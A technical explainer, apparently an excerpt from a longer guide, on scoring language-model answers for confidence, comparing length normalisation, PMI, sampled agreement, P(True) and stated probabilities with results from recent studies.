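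*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested length normalisation and PMI on models that take images as well as text. Both corrections raised accuracy when the right option was shorter and lowered it when it was longer. This is surprising for length normalisation, because dividing a negative log-probability by a larger length usually helps the longer option. On average, accuracy rose only slightly or fell. A developer can catch this trade-off by reporting accuracy separately for short and long correct answers.

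The choice of scoring rule can change which option is selected in many individual cases. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0 and 63.4 percent of the time.

### Familiar wording and the null prompt

A common phrase can have a high probability after almost any prompt. Holtzman, West and colleagues proposed a pointwise mutual information (PMI) correction for this in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). The null-prompt contrast follows the same idea by measuring how much the question raises the probability of the answer. An answer that is nearly as probable without the question therefore has a small contrast, even if its probability is high.

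The contrast can overrate rare answers. Suppose a model asked for New Zealand's capital gives "Wellington" a probability of .5, up from .0005 without the question, a thousandfold increase. "Whanganui", another New Zealand city, rises from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand, a ten-thousandfold increase. Whanganui therefore scores higher, although the model is 5,000 times as likely to answer Wellington. The contrast is safer for a short list of plausible options than for an open-ended set of candidates, where a rare word on the right topic can outscore the correct answer.

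*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) addresses a related problem, that a model may favour one label because the word is common or because of the examples in the prompt and their order. The paper estimates this bias by replacing the input with something meaningless, such as "N/A". Suppose a model reads a film review and gives "positive" a probability of .60 and "negative" .30. With "N/A" in place of the review, the probabilities are .80 and .10. Compared with "N/A", the review lowers the probability of "positive" by a quarter and triples that of "negative", so it is evidence for "negative".

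This correction works only if the rest of the prompt stays the same. A null prompt that is just "Answer:" can show that a word is common in general, but not that a particular set of instructions favours it. It is usually better to use the full reference prompt with the question blanked out. If the prompt lists lettered options, their order can also affect the score. *Consistency Without Alignment* randomises the order and uses two versions of each item. Averaging a candidate's scores over such versions reduces the effect of its letter and position.

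PMI had mixed results in the largest recent comparison of these adjustments. Qian and colleagues tested evaluation set-ups on 26 models with 2 billion parameters, using 80 tasks in four languages. They looked for scores that rose as training progressed, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. PMI won 66 percent of its comparisons on distance from chance but only 18 percent on rising with training. Character normalisation won 55 percent overall. In three larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, PMI's share of wins on distance from chance fell to 17 percent. These criteria measure how well a benchmark tracks a model's progress, so they don't directly show which adjustment best separates right answers from wrong ones.

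### Several wordings and several right answers

A model's probability for one answer can be split among many wordings. If it gives five wordings of the right answer .12 each and a wrong answer with only one usual wording .30, the wrong answer ranks first even though the right one has twice the total probability. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Neither length adjustment nor a null prompt adds the probabilities of the five wordings together.

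If someone can list the wordings, the remedy is to score each one and add up the probabilities:

$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_{a \in m} p(a \mid x),$$

where $m$ is the set of strings with the same meaning. This sum needs raw sequence probabilities, with the end token, because geometric means are not probabilities of separate outcomes. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also tracks the probability left outside all the listed meanings, which it calls unexpressed mass. In the example above, the right and wrong answers account for .90, and the remaining .10 could belong to other answers or to wordings that nobody listed.

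Grouping different wordings of the same answer doesn't help when a question has several right answers, as with the two defensible years for the Eagles' last Super Bowl win. If a model is asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War and gives the Royalists and the Parliamentarians a probability of .45 each, a cut-off of .50 rejects both correct answers.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 539 matched sets of questions. Each set had a question with one right answer, a related question with several right answers, and a version too vague to answer without clarification. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios averaged over five models.

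| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | .580 | .417 | .438 |
| Perplexity (per token) | .556 | .372 | .415 |
| Agreement among samples | .511 | .386 | .358 |
| Semantic entropy | .589 | .429 | .444 |

All four measures became worse at identifying bad answers. Sequence probability and agreement among samples declined by similar amounts, which makes sense because both depend on how the model spreads its probability over possible replies. The best remedy for a vague question is to clarify it in the reference prompt. If the question omits a date or place, the developer can add it once, before scoring any candidate. If a question allows several answers, comparing candidates with one another still makes sense, but a cut-off tuned on questions with a single answer does not apply.

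### Answers that follow reasoning

Reasoning models write out a train of thought, or trace, before they answer. The probability of an answer after the reference prompt is then an average over all the traces the model might write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r).$$

Here $p(r \mid x)$ is the probability of a trace and $p(a \mid x, r)$ is the probability of the answer after that trace. There are far too many traces to sum over, so software often reports $p(a \mid x, r)$ for the single trace the model wrote. This value can be very different from the average over all traces. Suppose 70 percent of traces conclude that the answer is 12 and 30 percent conclude that it is 15. If the model gives 12 a probability of .99 after a trace for 12 and .01 after a trace for 15, the average probability of 12 is about .70. A single trace gives either .99 or .01, which mostly shows what that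 trace concluded.

By the time a reasoning model states its answer, the preceding text has often settled it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five models on five benchmarks and found that 41 to 52 percent of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had a vision-language model reason and answer repeatedly on 200 mathematics problems, with all its earlier text still in the prompt. The first answer's log-probability was clearly below zero, but after one more round it was close to zero, which means a probability close to 1. On a different set of questions, predicted answers tended to have a higher probability when the reasoning mentioned them more often, even when they were wrong.

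Deleting the conclusion from a trace doesn't remove this influence. Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, gave 16 vision-language models a question about one image, along with reasoning the model had written about a similar image with a different answer, and compared the mean log-probabilities of the two answers. Deleting the old reasoning's final answer shifted the difference in favour of the current image's answer by .07 on average. Deleting the observations and deductions that supported the old answer shifted it by 2.07, which multiplies the ratio of the answers' geometric mean probabilities by about eight.

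Some methods score the trace as well as the answer. *PiCSAR* (2025) adds $\log p(r \mid x)$ to $\log p(a \mid x, r)$, which gives the joint log-probability of that trace and answer. The joint probability is one term in the sum above. Because a trace can have hundreds or thousands of tokens, its length can dominate the score, so one version divides the trace's log-probability by the number of tokens in the trace. *LUMOS* (2026) also includes the model's reasoning in the sequence when it scores answers on reasoning tasks. Neither method keeps the context the same for every candidate.

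A score based on a trace may reflect little more than the trace's length. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from a small open reasoning model and scored each solution by its lowest average token confidence over any stretch of 2,048 tokens. Ranking the solutions by length alone worked at least as well, and once Mallappa accounted for length, the score carried no information about correctness. The result comes from a single small model, but any trace-based score is easy to compare with length.

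Another option is to switch reasoning off and score the answer immediately after the prompt. This keeps the context fixed and takes one pass, but it measures how likely the model is to give the answer without reasoning first. That may be enough for recalling a capital city, but the right answer to a long calculation could get a very low probability even if the model usually finds it by reasoning.

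### Sampled agreement

Sampling solves the problems of wording and reasoning together. The developer has the model answer the reference prompt $n$ times, removes any reasoning, and counts how many answers mean the same as the candidate:

$$\hat{P}(a) = \frac{\text{number of samples that mean the same as } a}{n}.$$

An answer's sampled agreement is the share of samples that give it, which estimates its total probability across all wordings and all possible traces. If 7 out of 10 samples give 12, the sampled agreement of 12 is .7, even though the model may have assigned its final answer a probability near 1 at the end of every trace. The samples have to come from the reference prompt, even when another prompt produced the candidate. They should also use the model's unaltered probabilities, which usually means a temperature of 1 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens. A lower temperature inflates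 the most common answer's share. If the candidate is one of the samples, it should be left out of the count so that it isn't counted as a match for itself.

Sampling several answers takes much more compute than a single pass. Ten samples with 2,000-token traces require generating 20,000 tokens per question. But the same samples can score every candidate answer to a question, so the amount of sampling doesn't grow with the number of candidates. Comparing meanings takes extra work and can go wrong. Vashurin and colleagues warn that the models used for this were often trained on short texts and are less reliable for long answers.

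A small sample also leaves a lot of random error. If the true share is $p$, the standard error with $n$ samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. For a true share of .6, the standard error is about .15 with 10 samples and .05 with 100, so 10 samples can't reliably distinguish a true share of .6 from one of .5.

The most serious limitation of sampled agreement with a fixed reference prompt is that every answer missing from the samples scores zero. An answer with a true probability of 0.2 will be missing from ten samples about 11 percent of the time. Correct answers from a person or another model may never appear in the samples. Sampled agreement can't rank these answers because it gives them all the same score as nonsense.

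Two methods estimate how much probability the samples missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which *SENECA* (2026) describes, divides the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. If ten samples contain one answer five times, another three times and two others once each, the estimate is 2/10. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences* computes the total probability of the strings that the model did not produce, without adjusting for length. That total can include the probability of new wordings of answers already in the sample. Neither method estimates how much of the missing probability belongs to a particular candidate.

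A developer with access to token probabilities can also score an answer that none of the samples gave, by measuring its probability after each sampled trace and averaging the results. The score will be above zero, but it covers only the exact wording supplied. When most traces make one conclusion nearly certain, averaging over ten traces gives little more information than counting ten sampled answers as votes.

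Semantic entropy uses the same grouped samples but measures how spread out they are:

$$H(x) = -\sum_m P(m \mid x) \log P(m \mid x).$$

Entropy measures uncertainty about a question, so it has the same value for every candidate answer. In the arithmetic example, it is .61 for both 12 and 15, while sampled agreement is .7 for 12 and .3 for 15. *SENECA* distinguishes between entropy computed from the sample counts and entropy computed from the sequences' log-probabilities.

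Tests with human labels suggest that agreement between samples can be useful but is not reliably the best score. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared seven measures on four models and three sets of about 100 questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic confidence, one of the measures, is the share of samples that do not contradict the model's answer. It was the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones in 3 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, but the worst in 2. Raw sequence probability came first in 1 pairing and its length-normalised version in 2. Predictive entropy, which describes the whole question and does not group answers by meaning, came last in 9. With so few questions, the order could easily change in another test.

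### Ranking the options or writing an answer

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can compute the probability of every option and pick the highest, or let the model write a reply and extract its choice. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions. Gemma-4-31B scored 86.6 percent by log-probability and 45.7 percent by generation, while Qwen3.6-35B scored 59.2 percent by log-probability and 85.9 percent by generation. These two cases are far from typical, since the median gap among the eight affected models was 2.8 points.

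Generation depends on extracting the answer correctly. On the same benchmark, one model scored 0.3 percent when its outputs had to match the answer exactly and 80.0 percent when they only had to begin with it. Log-probability scoring avoids extraction but may make a model choose before it has done any reasoning. Berriche and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

A large gap also matters for confidence, because if the option with the highest probability differs from the one the model writes, the score describes a choice the model would not normally make. Running both methods on a few hundred questions and reading the answers where they disagree will show whether the cause is the extraction, the prompt or the missing reasoning.

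How the prompt presents the options also matters. An evaluator can list the options with letters and score the letters, or leave the options out and score each full answer separately. In Qian and colleagues' tests, scoring full answers without listing the options won 76 percent of comparisons for the small models, against 20 percent for scoring letters. For the larger models, the figures were 61 and 38 percent. Leaving the options out also suits a fixed reference prompt, because adding a new candidate then doesn't change the raw scores of the others.

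Scoring the likelihood of an answer the model didn't generate requires log-probabilities for tokens in the input. Software that runs an open-weight model locally can provide them, but a hosted service may return log-probabilities only for the tokens its model generates, or none at all. Log-probabilities for generated tokens are enough to score the model's own replies. They can also score a one-token label if the service includes that label in its list of likely alternatives.

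Other service limits can also interfere with a simple test. Berriche and colleagues found that Azure OpenAI required an output limit of at least 16 tokens, but one benchmark set it to five. Every request to GPT-5.4 failed, and the benchmark recorded a score of 0.3 percent from letters that happened to appear in the error messages. Raising the limit to 16 brought the score to 81.4 percent. A developer should therefore check the current documentation for the exact model and service, then send a test answer with known tokens. If the service returns only text, the developer can still sample several answers and measure how often they agree.

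## Asking the model whether the answer is correct

The probability of an answer depends on its wording and length as well as its content. P(True) measures confidence more directly by asking the model whether the answer is correct. It takes one forward pass per candidate answer and works for answers from any source.

### Computing P(True)

The software puts the question and the candidate into a fixed template, such as this one:

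> Question: What is the capital of New Zealand? Proposed answer: Wellington. Is the proposed answer correct? Reply with "True" or "False" only.

The question comes from the reference prompt. The software runs the model on this text up to where the reply would begin and reads the probabilities of the next token.

Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of .45 and "False" a probability of .10. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives

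$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F} = \frac{.45}{.45 + .10} = .818.$$

The remaining .45 of the probability is on other tokens, such as "The", "Yes" or a marker that opens a block of reasoning. Such a large share suggests that the model is not following the format. The normalised score does not show this, because probabilities of .0045 and .0010 would also give .818. Recording $p_T + p_F$ next to every score would reveal the problem, and the template is worth changing if the sum is often low.

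The word "True" can also take the form of several tokens, with or without a leading space or a capital letter. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of these variants before normalising. In terms of logits, the raw outputs $\ell$ that the model converts into probabilities, the formula is

$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{t \in T} e^{\ell_t} - \log \sum_{f \in F} e^{\ell_f}\Big),$$

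where $T$ and $F$ are the sets of variants and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. This is the same ratio as before, with $p_T$ and $p_F$ as the pooled probabilities.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses only the most probable variant of "True" and of "False". Suppose the .45 on "True" is .30 with a leading space and .15 without, and the .10 on "False" is .09 with and .01 without. Adding the variants gives .45/.55, or .82. Taking the larger variant of each word gives .30/.39, or .77, and reading only the variants without a space gives .15/.16, or .94. A cut-off tuned with one rule therefore doesn't carry over to another.

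A hosted service may return probabilities for only a few likely tokens. If "True" has a probability of .90, "False" is missing from the list, and the last token listed has a probability of .002, then "False" has at most .002 and P(True) is at least .90/.902, or about .998. Software that enters zero for the missing token will give many answers a score of exactly 1 and lose the differences between them.

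### The original experiments

P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers used four language models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, mostly without further training as assistants.

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions, where the larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options. But a model can do this by comparing the options with one another, without judging whether any of them is correct. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They then asked about one answer at a time, using a template that offered "(A) True" and "(B) False", and calculated the score from the probabilities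 of the two lettered choices rather than the words.

The first test of this format used the correct option from each question and a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. In the next test, the models judged their own answers to trivia questions, missing-word puzzles, arithmetic, school mathematics problems and programming tasks. Judging these answers is harder because a model usually rates its own mistakes as plausible, while a random wrong option may be absurd.

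Without examples from the same task in the prompt, the largest model separated right answers from wrong ones well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. For instance, it gave almost all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above .5. Adding 20 worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

Calibration generally improved with model size. Answers with P(True) above .5 were also more accurate than the model's answers overall, by a margin that grew with size. On hard tasks, however, the Brier score can make small models look better than large ones. The small models got almost every programming problem wrong, so they could get a very low Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

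Kadavath and colleagues improved performance further by showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. They list the answers James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, then ask whether James Monroe is correct. The list clearly helped on tasks with short answers, and helped less with programs and written mathematical solutions.

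The list gives the model rival answers to compare, and the repeated "Thomas Jefferson" shows which answer the model tends to give. The score therefore probably reflects some of the same information as agreement among samples. To use this method with a fixed reference prompt, a developer should sample the list once from that prompt and show the same list with every candidate. In the original experiments, the candidate was always one of the five samples. An answer from outside the model may not be on the list, which could lower its score.

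Later studies by Phalod and by Yeom and colleagues simplify the method. Both read the words "True" and "False" instead of letters, leave out the list of samples and mostly test instruction-tuned models. Reading the words avoids any bias towards the letter A, but the models may still lean towards "True". A developer who uses letters can cancel the bias towards A by swapping the letters' meanings and averaging the results. The good calibration in the 2022 study also depended on worked examples, so there is little reason to expect it from a one-line question to a different kind of model.

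### P(True) compared with the answer's probability

P(True) needs a second pass through the model, so it should outperform the scores available from the first pass to be worth using. Phalod, an independent researcher, tested whether it does in a May 2026 preprint, using five small open models on ARC-Challenge and on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to expose common misconceptions.

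Each model picked the option with the highest mean log-probability, then judged whether that pick was correct. The two baselines are softmax shares over the options, one computed from the mean log-probabilities and the other from the summed log-probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Model | ARC: mean | ARC: summed | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: mean | TruthfulQA: summed | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
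|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | .555 | .753 | .886 | .593 | .742 | .667 |
| Qwen-1.5B | .557 | .693 | .765 | .611 | .634 | .548 |
| Phi-2 | .547 | .693 | .759 | .590 | .659 | .608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | .484 | .537 | .525 | .562 | .503 | .363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | .511 | .533 | .463 | .614 | .578 | .494 |

On ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranks answers far better than mean log-probability for three of the models, and the gain for Qwen-7B is very large. On TruthfulQA, the gain for Qwen-7B falls to .074, and P(True) does worse than mean log-probability for three of the five models. TinyLlama's AUROC of .363 means it usually gave a wrong answer a higher P(True) than a right one.

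The summed baseline beats the mean baseline in eight of the ten comparisons, and it beats P(True) for every model on TruthfulQA. A study that reported only the mean baseline would make P(True) look much more useful than it is.

The comparison with the summed baseline is not quite like for like, because the sum picks its own answers and Phalod tests it on those. This can change which score looks better. If Qwen-7B answers only the 80 percent of ARC questions with the highest scores, its error rate is 37 percent with the mean, 27 percent with P(True) and 24 percent with the sum. The sum has a lower error rate than P(True) despite its lower AUROC, probably because it picks more correct answers in the first place. If the error rate can be at most 10 percent, the model can answer 46 percent of the questions with P(True), 33 percent with the sum and under 1 percent with the mean. Phalod does not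 apply all three scores to the same answers, which is the experiment a developer scoring fixed candidates would need.

The method of picking answers may also have inflated the gain on ARC-Challenge. Qwen-7B got only 60 percent of the questions right, while the five main models in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit averaged about 80 percent on the same benchmark under ordinary prompts. Mean log-probability favours long options, which may have led the model to pick answers that it rejected when asked about them. A better method might therefore have avoided some of the mistakes that P(True) detected.

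DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is a reasoning model, but it had to answer questions and check answers without reasoning. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 28 percent, barely better than guessing among four options. Its low AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how well it would check answers in normal use.

A better ranking did not guarantee better calibration. P(True) had a higher ECE than mean log-probability in six of the ten pairings of model and question set. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, the ECE was .239 with P(True) and .166 with mean log-probability, even though P(True) had a much better AUROC. Small changes to the check could also affect the ranking. When Phalod changed the template's opening sentence to present the task as an audit, the AUROC for Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA rose from .548 to .620, but the same change made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge.

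P(True) has also done poorly on larger models that write their own answers. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared it with perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as mean log-probability, on three sets of factual questions. These are the AUROCs, with refusals to answer counted as zero confidence:

| Model and score | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
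|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, P(True) | .493 | .523 | .563 |
| gpt-oss-120b, perplexity | .712 | .718 | .811 |
| Qwen3-235B, P(True) | .605 | .656 | .536 |
| Qwen3-235B, perplexity | .783 | .680 | .780 |

For gpt-oss-120b, P(True) was close to chance. Perplexity probably had an advantage, because researchers normally compute it under the generating prompt, where Kim and Kang found that token scores rank answers better. But that advantage can't explain why P(True) was close to chance.

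The scores can also contradict one another. Matta and colleagues asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model 1,500 SimpleQA questions and sampled 16 answers to each. If only one answer can be correct, the probabilities of the different answers should add up to 1. The P(True) totals differed from 1 by 4.13 on average. A total can't fall below 0, so many must have been far above 1. Most scores were close to certainty whether the answer was right or wrong, and their AUROC was .596, compared with .825 for sampled agreement.

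The totals can exceed 1, as in the Volvo B58 example, because the model judges each answer separately. Dividing each score by the total for its question would make the scores add up to 1 but would not change the order of answers to the same question.

### The language of the check

In multilingual use, the question, the answer and the request to judge the answer can each be in a different language. Most evaluations change all three languages together. Yeom and colleagues varied them separately, using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six languages: English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.

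The experiment used three sets of 960 questions. The first was a translated version of TriviaQA, the second was MMMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions, and the third was LSQA, a new set about the history, geography and culture of places where the six languages are spoken. Each model answered each question in all 36 combinations of question language and requested answer language. It then judged each answer six times, once in each language. The answer stayed the same across the six checks, so any difference in P(True) came from the wording around it.

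The words "True" and "False" stayed in English throughout. In French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, most of the tokenisers split at least one of the two translated words into several tokens. In French, for example, reading only the first token would then have measured a single letter that many other words also start with.

On average, the language of the check had little effect, changing AUROC by at most .02 and ECE by at most .04. French checks gave the lowest ECE on all three question sets. For some single answers, though, P(True) changed enormously. One model was asked in English when the Great Fire of London happened and correctly replied in French that it lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. P(True) was 1.00 when the check was in English or French, .18 in Korean, .03 in Japanese, .0001 in Chinese and .00000003 in Hindi. Yeom and colleagues chose this answer because it had the widest range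 of the 109 they examined, so it is far from typical.

The effect was small on average, but it still changed how the models compared. For questions and answers in English, Llama-3.2-3B had the second-lowest ECE of the ten models when the check was also in English, but the ninth-lowest when ECE was averaged over the other five check languages.

Requesting the answer in the same language as the question or the check raised AUROC by about .02 to .03 on LSQA and TriviaQA, but did not improve calibration. On MMMLU, the effects were several times smaller and were not distinguishable from zero in a test across the ten models. ECE was high on all three sets, between .27 and .37 on average, so in any language the raw P(True) of these models was a poor estimate of the chance that an answer was right.

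Yeom and colleagues also found that faulty correctness labels can hide a large effect. When they graded MMMLU answers by the chosen option, accuracy was 19.8 points higher for English questions than for Hindi. When a model graded the same answers, the gap was only 3.8 points, because the model accepted many wrong options. The 19.8-point gap may overstate the effect of language, since reviewers found serious translation errors in some Hindi questions.

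The simplest policy for a fixed reference prompt is to write the check in the language of the question and use that language for every candidate. If the candidates are in several languages, it is worth translating a few correct answers to see whether their scores stay close.

### When checking is easier than answering

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, because the model doesn't have to find the answer among everything it could write. For example, finding two factors of 8,633 is hard, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a model may fail to recall who wrote an obscure novel but recognise the author's name when it appears in the prompt.

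P(True) also avoids surface form competition, since every wording of the right answer can have a P(True) near 1. The totals can exceed 1 because answers do not compete for probability, and this lack of competition helps when several answers are correct.

Kadavath and colleagues argue that checking improves faster than answering as models grow, since accepting only answers with P(True) above .5 raised accuracy more in larger models. Any score that is informative about correctness would raise accuracy this way, including the answer's own probability, so the rise alone doesn't show that checking is easier. The larger gain in larger models is more relevant, but it comes from one family of models in 2022, and more recent results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B show that a large model can still have an uninformative P(True).

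Checking has no advantage when it takes the same work as answering. The prompt that Kadavath and colleagues used includes 33 × 849 with a proposed answer of 28,347, but the correct product is 28,017. The proposed answer has the right last digit and roughly the right size, so the quickest checks don't catch the mistake, and the model has to do most of the multiplication anyway.

Asking the model to check an answer also fails when the model has learned a popular misconception. Phalod's weaker results on TruthfulQA fit this explanation, although the preprint notes that the two benchmarks differ in several other ways.

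The performance of P(True) also depends on which model wrote the answers. Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of other sizes. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. P(True) may therefore get a better AUROC on a weak model's answers than on a strong model's. Models may also favour their own answers, even though the prompt usually doesn't explicitly identify who wrote them. The answers used to test P(True) should come from the same sources, in similar proportions, as the answers the developer plans to score.

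### Reasoning before the verdict

A model that gives its verdict immediately has to do all the checking in one pass. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can work through the multiplication or test each step of a proof. A single reasoning trace can largely determine the verdict, just as it can for an answer that follows reasoning, so a better score is the share of several sampled traces that end in "True".

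This method takes much more compute than sampled agreement when there are many candidates, because every candidate needs its own traces. With ten candidates, ten traces each and 2,000 tokens per trace, the model writes 200,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for sampled agreement. If the model checks each candidate by solving the question again and comparing the results, the two scores will measure nearly the same thing.

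The extra computation makes more sense when checking an answer uses a different method from solving the problem, such as substituting a proposed solution into an equation. It also makes sense for answers from outside the model that can't be ranked by agreement among its samples.

There is little direct evidence on how much reasoning improves P(True). Matta and colleagues report that chain-of-thought reasoning improved their measures of usefulness, which cover ranking and calibration, but did not make confidence scores coherent as probabilities. Tao and colleagues found that more reasoning helped GPT-5 express its confidence in words, which is a different measurement from P(True).

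Yeom and colleagues scored the same LSQA answers from Qwen3-8B with two versions of its chat template. One turned reasoning off. The other turned it on, but the software read the probabilities of "True" and "False" too early, before the model had written any reasoning.

| Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, but none written |
|---|---|---|
| Median P(True) | 1.000 | .516 |
| AUROC | .862 | .572 |
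| ECE | .236 | .143 |
| Brier score | .238 | .270 |

The ranking became almost random. ECE improved only because the scores moved towards the middle and about half the answers were correct, so a developer using ECE alone would have chosen the broken version.

Yeom and colleagues attribute this to the template, not to reasoning itself. A plausible cause is that the model was about to open a reasoning block, which would leave "True" and "False" with tiny probabilities that normalisation then magnified. The same mistake could explain the near-chance results for gpt-oss-120b, which is also a reasoning model, but that would need testing. A developer can rule out this mistake by checking that $p_T + p_F$ is close to 1 where the software reads the verdict. If the sum is much lower, the developer can turn reasoning off in the template or let the model finish reasoning first.

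## Asking for a stated probability or a grade

A model can also write its score as text. The developer shows it the question and a candidate answer, asks how likely the answer is to be correct, and reads the number in the reply. Unlike P(True), this works with a hosted service that returns only text. It also needs only one short reply per candidate, whereas sampled agreement needs many. However, the model's habits of writing numbers and hedges distort the score.

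### Ways to ask

The simplest request is for a number:

> Question: What is the capital of New Zealand? Proposed answer: Wellington. How likely is it that the proposed answer is correct? Reply with a number from 0 to 100 only.

A reply of 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 means the same stated confidence as .95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both numbers are meant to be the probability that the answer is correct, so a developer can compute the Brier score or ECE directly from such replies.

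In most studies, the model answers the question and states its confidence in the same reply. Scoring against a fixed reference prompt requires a separate request about a supplied answer, and fewer experiments cover that case. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) include one in their preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They showed 11 models answers from HaluEval, a dataset in which half the answers are true and half are invented. The models' stated confidence tended to be too high.

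The request involves choices besides its wording. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies five of them when scoring supplied claims: whether the prompt includes a source text, whether it highlights the relevant evidence, whether the model reasons first, whether it replies with a number or a yes or no, and whether the score comes from one reply or the mean of five. These choices also stay the same for every candidate.

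Models can also express confidence in words such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but", which then have to be converted to numbers. Tao and colleagues collected five human confidence ratings from 0 to 100 for each of 10,000 sentences and trained a small model to predict the average. Its mean squared error on test sentences was 51, a typical error of about 7 points. GPT-5's ratings of the same sentences had a mean squared error of 183, a typical error of about 14 points.

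The converted number measures how confident a sentence sounds to an average reader, but individual readers differ a lot. Tao and colleagues accept both 30 and 70 percent as reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". They also discarded ratings far from the average before testing, which makes the conversion look more exact than it is. Their method relies on hedges in the model's own reply, so for a supplied answer the developer would have to ask the model for a verdict in words, such as "probably correct".

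A model asked for its confidence in one answer can ignore the alternatives. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) had models list every plausible answer with probabilities that add up to 1, including "None of the above" when the question was open-ended. Compared with asking for a single number, this lowered GPT-4.1's ECE from .263 to .136 on multiple-choice questions and from .277 to .100 on open-ended ones. AUROC rose from .648 to .760 and from .679 to .718, respectively.

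When software rescaled the probabilities afterwards, instead of GPT-4.1 making them add up to 1 itself, the model did about as well on multiple choice (ECE .109, AUROC .750), but its AUROC on open questions fell to .674.

In these experiments the model proposed the candidates itself. A developer could supply the candidates instead, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Like softmax shares, the resulting scores would depend on which other candidates are in the list, and they would be misleading for a question with several right answers.

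The last format is a judge grade, which the model gives on a scale or rubric, often after written reasoning. The rubric determines what the grade measures. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied several common rubrics in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their correctness judge scores an answer from 1 to 5 for completeness and accuracy against a known right answer. Another judge scores from 1 to 5 whether the evidence supports the answer, and a third scores open-ended replies from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and depth.

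A grade can reward style and completeness as well as correctness. On a rubric like the third, a bare "Wellington" could get a lower mark than a long, well-organised reply with a factual error. If the grade is meant to measure confidence in correctness, the rubric should cover correctness alone and define what each mark means. Even then, only labelled answers can show how often an answer graded 4 out of 5 is right, because that grade does not mean an 80 percent chance.

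### Clustering on a few values

Models asked to state their confidence use very little of the scale. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different numbers, and more than half its replies were exactly 95. On a scale from 0 to 9, it used seven values but still answered mostly 8 or 9.

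This clustering limits where a developer can put a cut-off. Suppose the goal is at least 98 percent accuracy on the reviews the system keeps. One available cut-off rejected 23.6 percent of the reviews and reached 97.9 percent accuracy. The next one up rejected 39.7 percent. Clustering also produces ties when the task is to pick the best of ten drafts.

The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose uses the probabilities behind the digits. A model that writes "95" has also given some probability to other digits in each position, so the software can take the average:

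$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d).$$

Weighted scores can distinguish two answers for which the model writes "95". Suppose that for the first answer, the tens digit is 9 with probability .7 and 8 with probability .3, and the units digit is 5 with probability .8 and 0 with probability .2. The tens contribute 87 and the units 4, for a score of 91. If the second answer has the same units probabilities, but its tens digit is 9 with probability .95 and 8 with probability .05, its score is 93.5.

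The formula is an approximation because the probabilities for the units digit apply only after the tens digit the model wrote. It also assumes that each digit is its own token and that the number has two digits, so a reply of 100 needs separate handling. If a tokeniser stores "95" as one token, the average can be taken over whole numbers instead. A scale from 0 to 9 would avoid the approximation because it has only one digit, but Merdjanovska and colleagues did not test averaging with that scale.

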